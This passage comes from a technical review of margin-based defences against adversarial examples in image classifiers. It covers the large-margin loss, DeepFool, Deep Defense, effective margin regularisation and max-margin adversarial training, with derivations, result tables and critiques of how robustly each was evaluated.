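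The calculation depends on how Wu and Yu defined a step. If each step instead changes every pixel by 0.01, its length is 0.28 on a 784-pixel MNIST image, and the attack can easily use the whole budget. The clean accuracy still suggests that the training attack was mild. Strong adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but the adversarially trained LeNet scores 99.48%, the highest of the four methods and half a percentage point above ordinary training.

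On MNIST, the penalty's lead over adversarial training may therefore reflect both an inflated score for the penalty and a baseline that was not trained against the perturbation sizes used in the test. The CIFAR-10 comparison is fairer to the baseline, and adversarial training does better there at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

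## Deep Defense and the large-margin loss: penalties on an estimated distance

Wu and Yu reward a margin in feature space, which a network can enlarge without moving the boundary away from any input. Other researchers have tried to estimate the distance from each training example to the boundary in input space, using the slope of the network's scores at that example. The estimate takes little compute and doesn't change when the logits are rescaled, but it can be too large or too small by a large factor.

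### The first-order estimate

Let g(x) = f_y(x) − f_k(x) be the logit gap between the true class y and a rival class k. The boundary between the two classes is where g = 0. For a small change δ to the input,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

so δ reaches the approximate boundary when ∇g(x)·δ = −g(x). Hölder's inequality limits the effect of a change of a given length:

|∇g(x)·δ| ≤ ‖∇g(x)‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

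Any δ that closes the gap must therefore have an ℓp length of at least |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖_q, and some δ achieves exactly this length. The signed estimate of the distance is

d̃(x) = g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖_q

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the attack. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are duals of each other. If the gap is 10 and its gradient is (3, 4), the estimated distance is 10/5 = 2 in ℓ2, 10/7 ≈ 1.43 in ℓ∞ and 10/4 = 2.5 in ℓ1.

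Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the estimate stays the same. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier. It is also exact for a ReLU network if no unit switches on or off within the estimated distance of x. Otherwise, it ignores the resulting changes in slope.

A one-dimensional example shows how much curvature can matter. The gaps 1 − e^(−x) and e^x − 1 are both positive for x > 0 and zero at x = 0, so the true distance from a positive x to the boundary is x. The estimates differ widely (own calculation):

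| True distance | Estimate for 1 − e^(−x) | Estimate for e^x − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 147 | 0.99 |

The first function levels off, and its tiny slope makes the estimated distance to the boundary too large. The second gets steeper, and its estimate never exceeds 1. Overestimating is the more dangerous error for a regulariser, because training can raise the estimate by flattening the scores around the training examples without moving the boundary.

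Both errors occur in trained networks. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network with smooth activations to tell ships from planes, and used numerical optimisation to find the nearest boundary points. The first-order estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images very close to the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some images further away. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found the opposite error in one group of ten models. In every model, the mean estimate was larger than the mean distance found by DeepFool, which can itself only overestimate the distance. The estimate also became less accurate as the distance grew, so a method that widens the margins makes its own estimates less reliable.

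### The large-margin loss

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, apply a hinge to this estimate. With d̃_k for the signed estimate against rival class k, the loss for one example is

max over k ≠ y of max(0, γ − d̃_k(x))

or the sum over the rival classes instead of the maximum. Here γ is the desired distance, which acts as a cap. With γ = 1 and three rivals at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 3, the maximum version gives 0.5 and the sum gives 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.7. The maximum takes only the nearest rival into account, while the sum pushes away every rival closer than γ. A misclassified example has a negative distance to at least one rival, so its loss exceeds γ. The loss therefore also corrects mistakes, which Wu and Yu's ramp leaves to the ordinary loss.

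Elsayed and colleagues also apply the hinge at hidden layers. They replace x with the layer's output h and take the gradient with respect to h, so the distance estimates how far the hidden representation is from a change of label. Hidden distances depend on an arbitrary scale. If we double the weights and biases of one ReLU layer and halve the next layer's weights, every prediction stays the same but the hidden distance doubles. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses the same estimate to predict test accuracy and normalises the distances for this reason. The large-margin loss does not normalise them, so a network can satisfy a hidden-layer hinge by rescaling.

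The estimated distance has a gradient with respect to the input in its denominator. An exact training step would differentiate that gradient again with respect to the weights, which takes much more memory. Elsayed and colleagues therefore recompute the denominator in every forward pass but treat it as a constant in back-propagation. On MNIST, they found little difference in accuracy between this shortcut and the exact gradient.

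Scaling up the logits leaves the true estimate unchanged, so its exact gradient does not push towards larger logits. The shortcut loses this property. With the denominator held constant, the estimate appears to grow in proportion to the logits, which pushes each update towards enlarging them (own derivation). The next forward pass cancels the apparent gain, but the logits stay larger, which makes gradient masking more likely.

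The cap was also too high to matter at the input of the CIFAR-10 model. Elsayed and colleagues set the cap γ to between 5,000 and 20,000 at every layer, while the mean estimated distance at the input was about 100 on test images, compared with about 70 after ordinary training. The distance for a typical image therefore stayed below γ, and the input term rewarded increases in distance linearly, as if there were no cap.

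Their robustness tests used the fast gradient sign method, which is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and an iterated version that resembles PGD without a random start. In white-box tests the attack used the defended network's own gradients. In black-box tests it used those of an ordinarily trained network. The main results at a budget of 0.1 were:

- On MNIST, the best large-margin model classified 90% of the black-box examples correctly, against 67% for ordinary training. Clean accuracy was 99.4% for both.
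- On CIFAR-10, the model with an ℓ1 margin did about 14 percentage points better than ordinary training on black-box examples. Clean accuracy was around 90% for both.
- On ImageNet, white-box accuracy under the one-step attack was 44%, against 33% for ordinary training, and black-box accuracy was 59%. Clean accuracy was 78% for both.

Models with hinges at all layers were more robust than those with a hinge only at the input. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy. The loss also helped with problems unrelated to attacks. When 80% of the MNIST training labels were wrong, test accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training.

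These attacks are too weak to establish robustness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 is about six times the usual ImageNet budget, yet even the undefended network kept 33% accuracy under the one-step attack. Black-box attacks are weaker still because they don't use the defended network's gradients. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) later retested the input-space version of the loss under AutoAttack.

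### How DeepFool repeats the estimate

If the scores curve, it helps to recompute the slope along the way. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced, starts at the original image and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the logit gap and its gradient for every rival class.
2. Choose the rival with the smallest estimated distance.
3. Move to that rival's approximate boundary, by −g·∇g / ‖∇g‖² in the ℓ2 norm.

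The iteration stops when the label changes. The perturbation Δ is the sum of all the steps, multiplied by 1.02 to push the image just across the boundary. With two classes, the iteration is Newton's method for finding a zero of g.

On the steepening function e^x − 1, starting from x = 3, the first five steps have lengths 0.95, 0.87, 0.69, 0.39 and 0.10 and end within 0.005 of the boundary (own calculation). Repeating the step corrects the first estimate, which was too small by a factor of three. Repetition does not help on the flattening function 1 − e^(−x). The first step has length 19.1 and lands far across the boundary, so the label changes and DeepFool stops with a perturbation six times as long as necessary.

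Searching back along the same line would fix this second case. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested such a search on their network, moving in the direction of the first-order estimate until the label changed. The distance they moved was on average 1.06 times the distance to the nearest boundary point they had found, although for 7% of the images the line left the range of valid images before the label changed.

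Even without overshooting, DeepFool can miss the nearest boundary point. The shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) points out that DeepFool's perturbation may not. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their greedy procedure isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but it compared well with the attacks of its time. On an MNIST convolutional network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 20% of the length of the image, compared with 25% for the much slower optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues.

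### Deep Defense

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, turned DeepFool into a regulariser. With ρ = ‖Δ‖ / ‖x‖ for the size of the perturbation relative to the input, they minimise

Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σ_correct exp(−c·ρᵢ) + λ Σ_wrong exp(d·ρᵢ)

where c and d are positive constants. For a correctly classified example, the penalty falls as the perturbation needed to change its label grows. For a misclassified example, DeepFool aims at the true class, so ρ measures how far the input is from being classified correctly, and the penalty falls as this distance shrinks.

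Yan and colleagues first tried a linear penalty, but a few very robust examples dominated it and they could not find a good balance between robustness and accuracy. The exponential penalty concentrates on fragile examples. With c = 25, which they used for MNIST and most CIFAR-10 experiments, it is about 43 times steeper at ρ = 0.05 than at ρ = 0.2 (own calculation). Examples far from the boundary therefore have almost no influence, which works like a soft cap.

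Because the method divides by ‖x‖, it averages distances relative to each image's norm. An image with norm 10 needs a perturbation twice as large as an image with norm 5 to have the same ρ. The penalty therefore requires larger absolute distances for brighter images, although an attacker with a fixed limit on perturbation size can move every image equally far.

To train the network, Yan and colleagues need to know how Δ depends on its weights. Each DeepFool step is computed from the network's scores and their input gradients, which both depend on the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = w·h(x) + b with ReLU outputs h(x), the input gradient is the sum of the active units' incoming weight vectors, each multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight. Yan and colleagues compute input gradients with a "reverse" network that shares the original weights and runs from output to input.

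Deep Defense then chains the copies, one for each DeepFool step, and back-propagates through the whole chain as if through a recurrent network. The result is differentiable except at isolated points, such as where a ReLU unit switches. Unlike the large-margin loss, it includes the effect of the weights on the slope. Since the scale of the logits does not affect any DeepFool step, the exact gradient does not favour larger logits (own derivation). Training can still lower the penalty by making DeepFool overshoot, because the penalty depends on the length of the perturbation rather than the distance at which the label first changes.

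Back-propagating through several attack steps takes a lot of computation, and Yan and colleagues applied the penalty only to networks that had already been trained. They fine-tuned for 5 epochs on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, 10 epochs were enough for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and 1 epoch was enough for ResNet-18. Starting from a trained network also makes sense because it already classifies most examples correctly, so the penalty can widen their margins from the start.

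### Deep Defense's original results

Yan and colleagues compared Deep Defense with the original network and with adversarial training on a fixed set of DeepFool examples. In the results below, the two distances are the mean ℓ2 lengths of the perturbations found by DeepFool and by Carlini and Wagner's attack. PGD has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Training | Clean (%) | DeepFool distance | Carlini–Wagner distance | PGD accuracy (%) |
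|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Ordinary | 98.31 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Adversarial, fixed set | 98.49 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 4.11 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Deep Defense | 98.65 | 1.64 | 1.58 | 33.18 |
| MNIST, LeNet | Ordinary | 99.02 | 1.48 | 1.40 | 26.17 |
| MNIST, LeNet | Adversarial, fixed set | 99.18 | 1.90 | 1.71 | 50.67 |
| MNIST, LeNet | Deep Defense | 99.34 | 2.05 | 1.84 | 64.54 |
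| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | Ordinary | 79.74 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 21.34 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | Adversarial, fixed set | 80.65 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 27.08 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | Deep Defense | 81.70 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 45.05 |

Deep Defense had the highest clean accuracy and the largest distances on all three networks. On ImageNet it increased the mean DeepFool distance from 0.29 to 0.45 for AlexNet and from 0.69 to 1.03 for ResNet-18, and clean accuracy rose slightly on both.

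Some of the measured gain comes from the choice of attack. On LeNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack found perturbations that were shorter than DeepFool's by 0.08 for the ordinary network and by 0.21 for Deep Defense. Deep Defense increased the mean distance by 39% when measured with DeepFool, but by 31% when measured with Carlini and Wagner's attack (own calculation). A network trained to resist DeepFool may well resist it better than it resists other attacks. On the CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's attack found longer perturbations than DeepFool, so their attack was probably not well tuned there.

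The comparison is lenient in other ways. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.01 is less than a third of the customary 8/255, and the baseline's adversarial examples were not updated as the network changed. Wu and Yu later compared Deep Defense with PGD adversarial training and found mixed results. The evidence supports an increase in the average margin over ordinary training, but not an advantage over proper adversarial training.

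### The successor: which distances to penalise

The same three researchers extended the method in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019), this time mainly to improve clean accuracy. They stopped dividing by the length of the input and compared several ways of combining the distances. One option was to average the penalty over all examples. The other was to penalise a correct example only if it had the smallest distance of its class in the batch and was among the smallest 20% overall. They combined each with a linear, an inverse and an exponential penalty, and measured the test error of a fully connected MNIST network, which was 1.79% without a penalty:

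| Correct examples penalised | Linear | Inverse | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.26% | 1.18% | 0.94% |
| Only those with the smallest distances | 1.28% | 0.97% | 0.90% |

The network performed worse with the linear average than with no penalty. The exponential solved most of this problem without discarding any examples. Restricting the penalty to the smallest distances then lowered the error by only 0.04 points, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03 across five runs. An average-margin penalty can therefore work almost as well as one aimed at the smallest margins, as long as it gives little weight to examples with large margins.

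Yan and colleagues also tested the shortcut that Elsayed and colleagues use, which blocks the gradient through the slope. It raised the error from 0.90% to 1.46%. Elsayed and colleagues had found that it made little difference on MNIST, but they used another network and a penalty based on a single linear step. Neither comparison measured robustness.

The full method lowered the clean error and increased the mean distance on every network tested:

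| Network | Clean error, before and after | Mean distance, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.87% → 0.56% | 1.07 → 2.21 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 5.96% → 5.75% | 0.16 → 0.32 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.85% → 23.54% | 0.82 → 1.74 |

The distances were measured only with DeepFool, the attack used in training, so they may overstate the gain. Even if they are accurate, the mean distance of 0.32 on CIFAR-10 is below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An epoch took 6 to 14 times as long as in ordinary training and needed 2 to 4 times the memory. Yan and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for large problems.

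### Effective margin regularisation

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization* (Liu and Chan, 2022) starts from a weakness of cross-entropy. Once the model classifies an example correctly, training can reduce the loss by scaling up the logits instead of widening the margin.

Their "effective margin" is the first-order ℓ2 estimate for the nearest rival class. They do not reward it directly, but penalise the steepness of every logit at the training examples:

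minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_k ‖∇ₓf_k(xᵢ)‖²

Scaling up the logits now raises the penalty. A larger gap still lowers the cross-entropy, and with limited slopes, the way to widen the gap that adds least to the penalty is to increase the distance. In effect, Liu and Chan control the denominator of the estimate and let cross-entropy raise the numerator, while the large-margin loss holds the denominator constant.

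For a linear classifier, the gradient of each logit is its weight vector, so the penalty is weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. If λ is large, the scores stay near zero, where the logistic loss is nearly linear, and the solution approaches the one that maximises the average margin. If λ is very small and the classes are separable, it approaches the maximum-margin solution of an SVM (own derivation). The method therefore does not consistently favour the average margin over the minimum.

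Without adversarial training, the penalty was much more effective on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Liu and Chan used ℓ∞ PGD with a budget of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.031, about 8/255, on CIFAR-10:

| Training | MNIST clean (%) | MNIST PGD (%) | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.001 | 98.41 | 24.41 | 82.10 | 0.68 |
| Gradient penalty | 97.50 | 87.56 | 69.78 | 16.37 |
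| Adversarial training, weight decay 0.001 | 98.68 | 92.62 | 60.27 | 32.47 |
| Adversarial training with gradient penalty | 98.68 | 92.78 | 62.79 | 33.41 |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty alone lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and gave half the robust accuracy of adversarial training. On MNIST, it raised the mean effective margin to 4.41 on training images but only to 2.24 on test images. With weight decay alone, the two means were almost equal. One plausible explanation is that the penalty partly flattens the scores around the training images, which raises the estimated distance there without moving the boundary as far.

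The original penalty requires one gradient per class. For larger networks, Liu and Chan penalise the gradient of a weighted mean of the logits, with more weight on the larger ones. This requires only one extra backward pass, but the connection to the margin is weaker. The network can subtract the same function of x from every logit so that the weighted mean is constant. The penalty is then zero, while every logit gap, and so every distance, is unchanged (own derivation). The approximation still helped, though PGD accuracy on the MNIST network was 77.09%, compared with 87.56% for the original penalty.

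Liu and Chan tested this version under AutoAttack, on a large residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Adding it to adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 50.31% to 52.20% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.35% to 85.74%. Adding it to TRADES raised robust accuracy from 52.19% to 52.73% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. It made each training step 31% longer for adversarial training and 25% longer for TRADES.

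The same experiment shows why methods that control logit scale should be tested with a second attack as well as PGD. Combined with adversarial training, hypersphere embedding, which fixes the lengths of the features and the last layer's weights, reached 59.80% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, five points more than the gradient penalty. Under AutoAttack its accuracy fell to 51.88%, slightly below the gradient penalty's.

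## Max-margin adversarial training: measuring the distance by attack

A first-order estimate of the margin is inaccurate where the network's scores curve. In max-margin adversarial training (MMA), Ding and colleagues instead measure the margin with an attack that stops at the decision boundary, and train the network on the point where the attack stops. They state that the method aims to maximise the average margin. MMA resembles ordinary adversarial training, except that each example has its own perturbation budget, which changes with its current margin.

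The objective is

minimise Σ_correct max(0, d_max − d(xᵢ, yᵢ)) + β · Σ_wrong ℓ(f(xⱼ), yⱼ)

where d is the input-space margin, d_max is the cap and β balances the two sums. Below the cap, every extra unit of distance earns the same reward, whereas Deep Defense gives fragile examples much more weight. If the network classifies every example correctly and no margin exceeds the cap, minimising this objective is the same as maximising the average margin.

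### The gradient of the margin

The margin is hard to differentiate because it is the solution of a minimisation whose constraint depends on the network's weights θ. For an example x with label y, let

L(δ, θ) = max over k ≠ y of f_k(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)

This is the negative of the logit margin, so it is zero on the boundary. The shortest successful perturbation δ* is the shortest δ that raises L to zero, and its length is the margin. After a small change in the weights, δ* has to move so that L stays at zero:

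∇_θL + ∇_δL · ∂δ*/∂θ = 0

In the ℓ2 norm, the shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle, so δ* is parallel to ∇_δL. Combining these two facts gives

∇_θ d = −∇_θL(δ*, θ) / ‖∇_δL(δ*, θ)‖

The margin's gradient is therefore a scaled loss gradient at the nearest boundary point. To increase the margin, training holds that point fixed and lowers the loss there. (The formula that Ding and colleagues print lacks the minus sign, but their algorithm moves in the right direction.)

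The linear classifier with score w·x and w = (3, 4) illustrates the result. For x = (2, 1), the nearest boundary point is (0.8, −0.6). The gradient of the score with respect to w at that point is the point itself, and dividing it by ‖w‖ = 5 gives a margin gradient of (0.16, −0.12). Differentiating the margin w·x/‖w‖ directly at x gives the same vector. This vector is perpendicular to w, so the update turns the boundary without rewarding longer weights. The gradient of the score at x would be (2, 1), which does reward longer weights (own calculation).

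The formula requires a smooth loss, a smooth norm and a unique δ*. For ReLU networks and the ℓ∞ norm, which are not smooth, Ding and colleagues prove a weaker result: a suitable step that lowers the loss at δ* still increases the margin. Both results concern one example at a time, and an update that increases one example's margin can reduce another's.

### The training algorithm

Ding and colleagues found the gradient of L unstable, because the highest-scoring rival class can change abruptly. They replace the maximum with a smooth version:

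L_soft = log Σ_{k≠y} exp(f_k) − f_y

The soft loss is zero exactly where the network gives the true class a probability of one half. The true class can still have the highest score there, so the soft boundary is never further from the example than the real one. With ten classes, the two losses differ by at most log 9, or about 2.2.

Each training step then works as follows:

1. Split the batch into correctly and incorrectly classified examples.
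2. Run PGD on each correct example, with a budget equal to the distance found for it in the previous epoch.
3. Search along the line from the original image through the PGD result for the point where L_soft is zero. If PGD succeeded, search inwards; if it failed, search outwards, up to 1.05 times d_max. Ten bisection steps locate the crossing.
4. Keep the boundary point if its distance is less than d_max.
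5. Update the weights, using the cross-entropy loss on the incorrect examples with weight 1, on the correct examples with weight 1/3, and on the boundary points with weight 2/3.

PGD takes 10 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. The bisection adds only forward passes, so an MMA training step takes somewhat longer than an adversarial training step with the same number of PGD steps (own estimate).

Bisection prevents the overshooting that can affect DeepFool, but it cannot correct a poor search direction. If PGD moves toward a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest, the measured distance is too large. The soft boundary introduces an error that makes the distance too small, so the estimate is not a reliable upper or lower bound on the margin.

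Using cross-entropy in place of L_soft does no further harm at the boundary points. Its gradient equals the gradient of L_soft times the combined probability of the wrong classes, which is always one half there. The cross-entropy is always ln 2 at these points, so it cannot be used to tell whether the margins are growing (own derivation). Ding and colleagues instead monitor the average margin on 5,000 held-out images and keep the checkpoint where it is largest.

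The algorithm omits the factor 1/‖∇_δL‖ from the gradient of the average margin, although this factor differs between examples. Suppose the loss rises by 10 per unit of distance near image A's boundary point and by 1 near image B's. Lowering the loss by 0.1 at both points adds about 0.01 to A's margin and 0.1 to B's. The gradient of the average margin would therefore give B's loss gradient ten times the weight of A's, but MMA weights them equally. Each update thus follows a weighted sum of margin gradients in which examples with steeper loss count for more. If enlarging A's margin shrinks B's, the update can lower the average margin (own derivation). *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) raises the same objection and restores the factor.

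### Why the clean loss was needed

The objective contains no ordinary (clean) loss on correctly classified images. When Ding and colleagues trained without it, the loss became very flat around the inputs, and PGD had trouble finding the nearest boundary point. This made the training attack too weak to identify which part of the boundary to move. Adding the clean loss made the loss surface steeper. Of the three pairs of weights they tried, 1/3 for the clean loss and 2/3 for the boundary loss gave the best results.

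The boundary loss probably allows this flatness because it barely depends on the scale of the logits. In a two-class network, the two logits are equal on the boundary, so doubling them leaves their difference at zero and the boundary loss unchanged. The clean loss does fall as the true class's score rises at the original image, so minimising it makes the descent to the boundary steeper (own derivation).

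Two CIFAR-10 networks with a cap of 32/255 show the effect. Ding and colleagues attacked each network with PGD on its own gradients, then added adversarial examples made for other networks. The added examples reduced robust accuracy at 8/255 from 53.70% to 46.31% for the network trained with the boundary loss alone, and from 50.20% to 47.18% for the one trained with the clean loss as well. Attacks that use a network's own gradients should be the most effective, so a large drop means that the direct attack was missing adversarial examples.

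The clean loss also lowered clean accuracy, from 86.11% to 84.36%, and raised the average robust accuracy over eight budgets from 21.14% to 22.51%. Ding and colleagues attribute this surprising result to the stronger training attack, which shifts the emphasis of training towards robustness.

### Adversarial training with a fixed budget

The same framework shows how ordinary adversarial training affects margins. Let ρ be the highest value that L reaches within the fixed budget ε before an update, and suppose that the update lowers this worst-case loss. Ding and colleagues prove that the distance needed to reach the old level ρ then cannot shrink. The relation between this distance and the margin depends on the budget:

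| Budget | Old worst-case loss ρ | Quantity that the update raises |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the margin | At most 0 | A lower bound on the margin |
| Equal to the margin | 0 | The margin itself |
| Larger than the margin | At least 0 | An upper bound on the margin |

("Raises" here includes leaving the quantity unchanged.)

A one-dimensional example shows how an excessive budget can do harm. Suppose the loss at distance δ is δ − 1, so the margin is 1, and the budget is 2, so the worst-case loss is 1. An update then changes the curve so that it crosses zero at 0.5 and rises from there with slope 1/3. The worst-case loss falls to 0.5, and the distance at which the loss reaches 1 grows from 2 to 3.5, but the margin shrinks to 0.5 (own calculation).

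A small budget does not guarantee a larger margin either. With a budget of 0.5, the original worst-case loss is −0.5. An update could lower it to −0.6 but make the curve steeper at larger distances, so that it crosses zero at 0.8 instead of 1. Unlike an upper bound, which guarantees no protection, the lower bound still guarantees that the example is protected up to the budget.

The theorem uses the logit loss L. Ding and colleagues argue that the lower-bound result holds approximately for cross-entropy, as long as the budget does not exceed the distance to the soft boundary.

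Margins are close to zero when training begins, so a large fixed budget should cause trouble early on. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 24/255 ended with 10.90% clean accuracy, about the level of guessing. When Ding and colleagues increased the budget linearly from zero over 50 epochs, clean accuracy reached 58.36% and robust accuracy at 8/255 was 41.13%. The theorem predicts this improvement, but a gradual increase in difficulty could also help for other reasons.

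Ding and colleagues also tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images under ℓ2 attack. They compared MMA-3.0 (MMA with a cap of 3.0) with PGD-2.5 (adversarial training with a budget of 2.5). At the end of training, 20.4% of the images had margins below 0.05 with MMA-3.0, against 37.8% with PGD-2.5. They conclude that adversarial training leaves the margins of hard examples small and enlarges margins that are already wide.

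Much of this difference may come from images that the models misclassify even without an attack. Ding and colleagues assign these images a margin of zero, and PGD-2.5's training budget, five times the customary one, greatly lowers clean accuracy. On clean test images, PGD-2.5 misclassified 34.8% and MMA-3.0 17.9%. This gap of 16.9 percentage points is nearly as large as the 17.4-point gap in the share of tiny margins (own calculation), although error rates on the training images may differ.

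Their measurements with Carlini and Wagner's attack, on 1,000 test images, allow a fairer comparison:

| Training | Clean (%) | 25th-percentile distance | Median distance | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1.0 | 83.8 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| PGD-2.5 | 65.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 1.19 |
| MMA-2.0 | 84.2 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| MMA-3.0 | 81.2 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

PGD-2.5 has the largest mean distance, but its clean accuracy is 16 points lower than that of MMA-3.0. PGD-1.0 and MMA-2.0 have similar clean accuracy and almost the same distribution of distances. MMA's advantage here is that it reaches a reasonable balance between clean accuracy and distance without a carefully chosen budget.

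### The original CIFAR-10 scores

The main experiments use ℓ∞ attacks and a 28-layer residual network. Each network was tested with 10 direct PGD attacks of 100 steps and 310 attacks transferred from other networks, and an image counted as robust only if all 320 failed. The table gives accuracies in percent. The number in each name is the cap or the training budget in units of 1/255. The last column is the area under the accuracy curve up to 32/255, which equals the mean capped margin. I calculated this area by joining the published accuracies with straight lines.

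| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Mean capped margin (× 1/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 | 8.1 |
| PGD-16 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 | 8.8 |
| MMA-12 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 24.07 | 11.45 | 7.9 |
| MMA-20 | 86.56 | 66.92 | 46.89 | 29.83 | 16.55 | 8.6 |
| MMA-32 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 31.49 | 18.91 | 8.9 |
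| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 33.04 | 18.23 | 9.3 |

At 8/255, MMA-32 leads PGD-8 by 0.7 points. A second MMA-32 network with a different random seed scored 45.95%, so this lead is within the variation between runs. The lead is much larger at 12/255 and 16/255. PGD-16 has nearly the same mean capped margin as MMA-32, but its clean accuracy is 15.5 points lower.

TRADES does better than MMA-32 at every budget up to 12/255 and has a larger mean capped margin, even though its training budget was fixed at about 8/255. But the comparison favours TRADES because Ding and colleagues used a published TRADES model with a larger network.

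MMA is much less sensitive to its cap than adversarial training is to its budget. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers MMA's clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Raising the fixed budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers adversarial training's by 16.3 points, and at 24/255 adversarial training fails. The cap has less effect because d_max only determines when an example stops contributing. An image with a margin of 5/255 produces a training point at 5/255 whether the cap is 12/255 or 32/255. MMA-32 classifies only 0.81% of test images correctly at 32/255, so on test images the criterion is close to an uncapped average.

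On MNIST, whether TRADES or MMA is more robust depends on the attack budget. At 0.3, TRADES had 94.11% robust accuracy and MMA 92.59%. At 0.4, which exceeds the TRADES training budget, TRADES fell to 0.05% and MMA only to 85.24%. Adversarial training with a gradually increasing budget did slightly better than MMA at both, so MMA's individual budgets brought no extra benefit on MNIST.

### The AutoAttack re-evaluation

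Croce and Hein tested the released MMA-32 network with AutoAttack in 2020, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 47.18% to 41.44%. This reversed its ranking against Mądry and colleagues' released network. MMA-32 had been 2.5 points ahead under the combined attacks in Ding and colleagues' original paper, but AutoAttack lowered the other network's score only from 44.68% to 44.04%, which put MMA-32 2.6 points behind. TRADES stayed at about 53%. The original tests therefore overestimated MMA's robustness, although they were accurate for the competing methods.

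Both competing networks are larger than MMA-32, which may explain part of its deficit but not all of it. Xu and colleagues later trained the same network with MMA and with adversarial training, and adversarial training did better under AutoAttack at all five budgets.

The individual attacks on MMA-32 indicate what the original evaluation had missed:

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Automatic PGD, cross-entropy | 50.12 |
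| Automatic PGD, DLR loss, untargeted | 50.26 |
| Automatic PGD, DLR loss, targeted | 41.74 |
| FAB, untargeted | 47.18 |
| FAB, targeted | 42.47 |
| Square Attack | 55.53 |
| AutoAttack | 41.44 |

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while the targeted attack used here aims at each of the nine wrong classes in turn. With the DLR loss, switching from the untargeted to the targeted attack lowered accuracy by 8.5 points for MMA-32 but by only 1.8 for Mądry and colleagues' network. The gradients of MMA-32 are evidently usable, but without a target they often lead the attack towards a class whose boundary is too far away to reach.

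This also explains why Ding and colleagues found no gradient masking in an earlier check. They ran a gradient-free attack on 100 test images, and it never succeeded where PGD had failed. Such a check can detect useless gradients, but it may miss gradients that point towards the wrong class. Square Attack, also gradient-free, was the weakest attack in the table.

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) gives further evidence that MMA-32's scores are a poor guide to distance. For each of 19 robust networks, it ranks CIFAR-10 test images by logit margin and by input-space margin, the latter estimated with FAB. The Kendall rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they agree completely, was 0.28 for MMA-32, the lowest of all, and between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of the others. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.28 means the logit margin orders 64%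 of image pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing (own calculation).

The weakness probably affected training as well as testing. MMA searches for the boundary with an untargeted PGD attack, and its soft loss has the same gradient direction as cross-entropy. If this attack behaves like the untargeted attacks in the table, it misses the nearest boundary point for a substantial share of images. For those images, MMA would move a more distant part of the boundary and record too large a margin. The average margin used to choose the checkpoint would therefore also be too large (own inference).

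The problem seems to grow with the cap and the budget. At 8/255, transferred attacks lowered accuracy below the direct PGD figure by 0.2 points for MMA-12, 1.9 for MMA-20 and 3.0 for MMA-32. At 16/255, they lowered it by 11.1 points for MMA-32, from 30.01% to 18.91%, but by only 0.04 for PGD-8. Croce and Hein tested MMA-32 only at 8/255, so its apparent advantage at larger budgets is especially uncertain.

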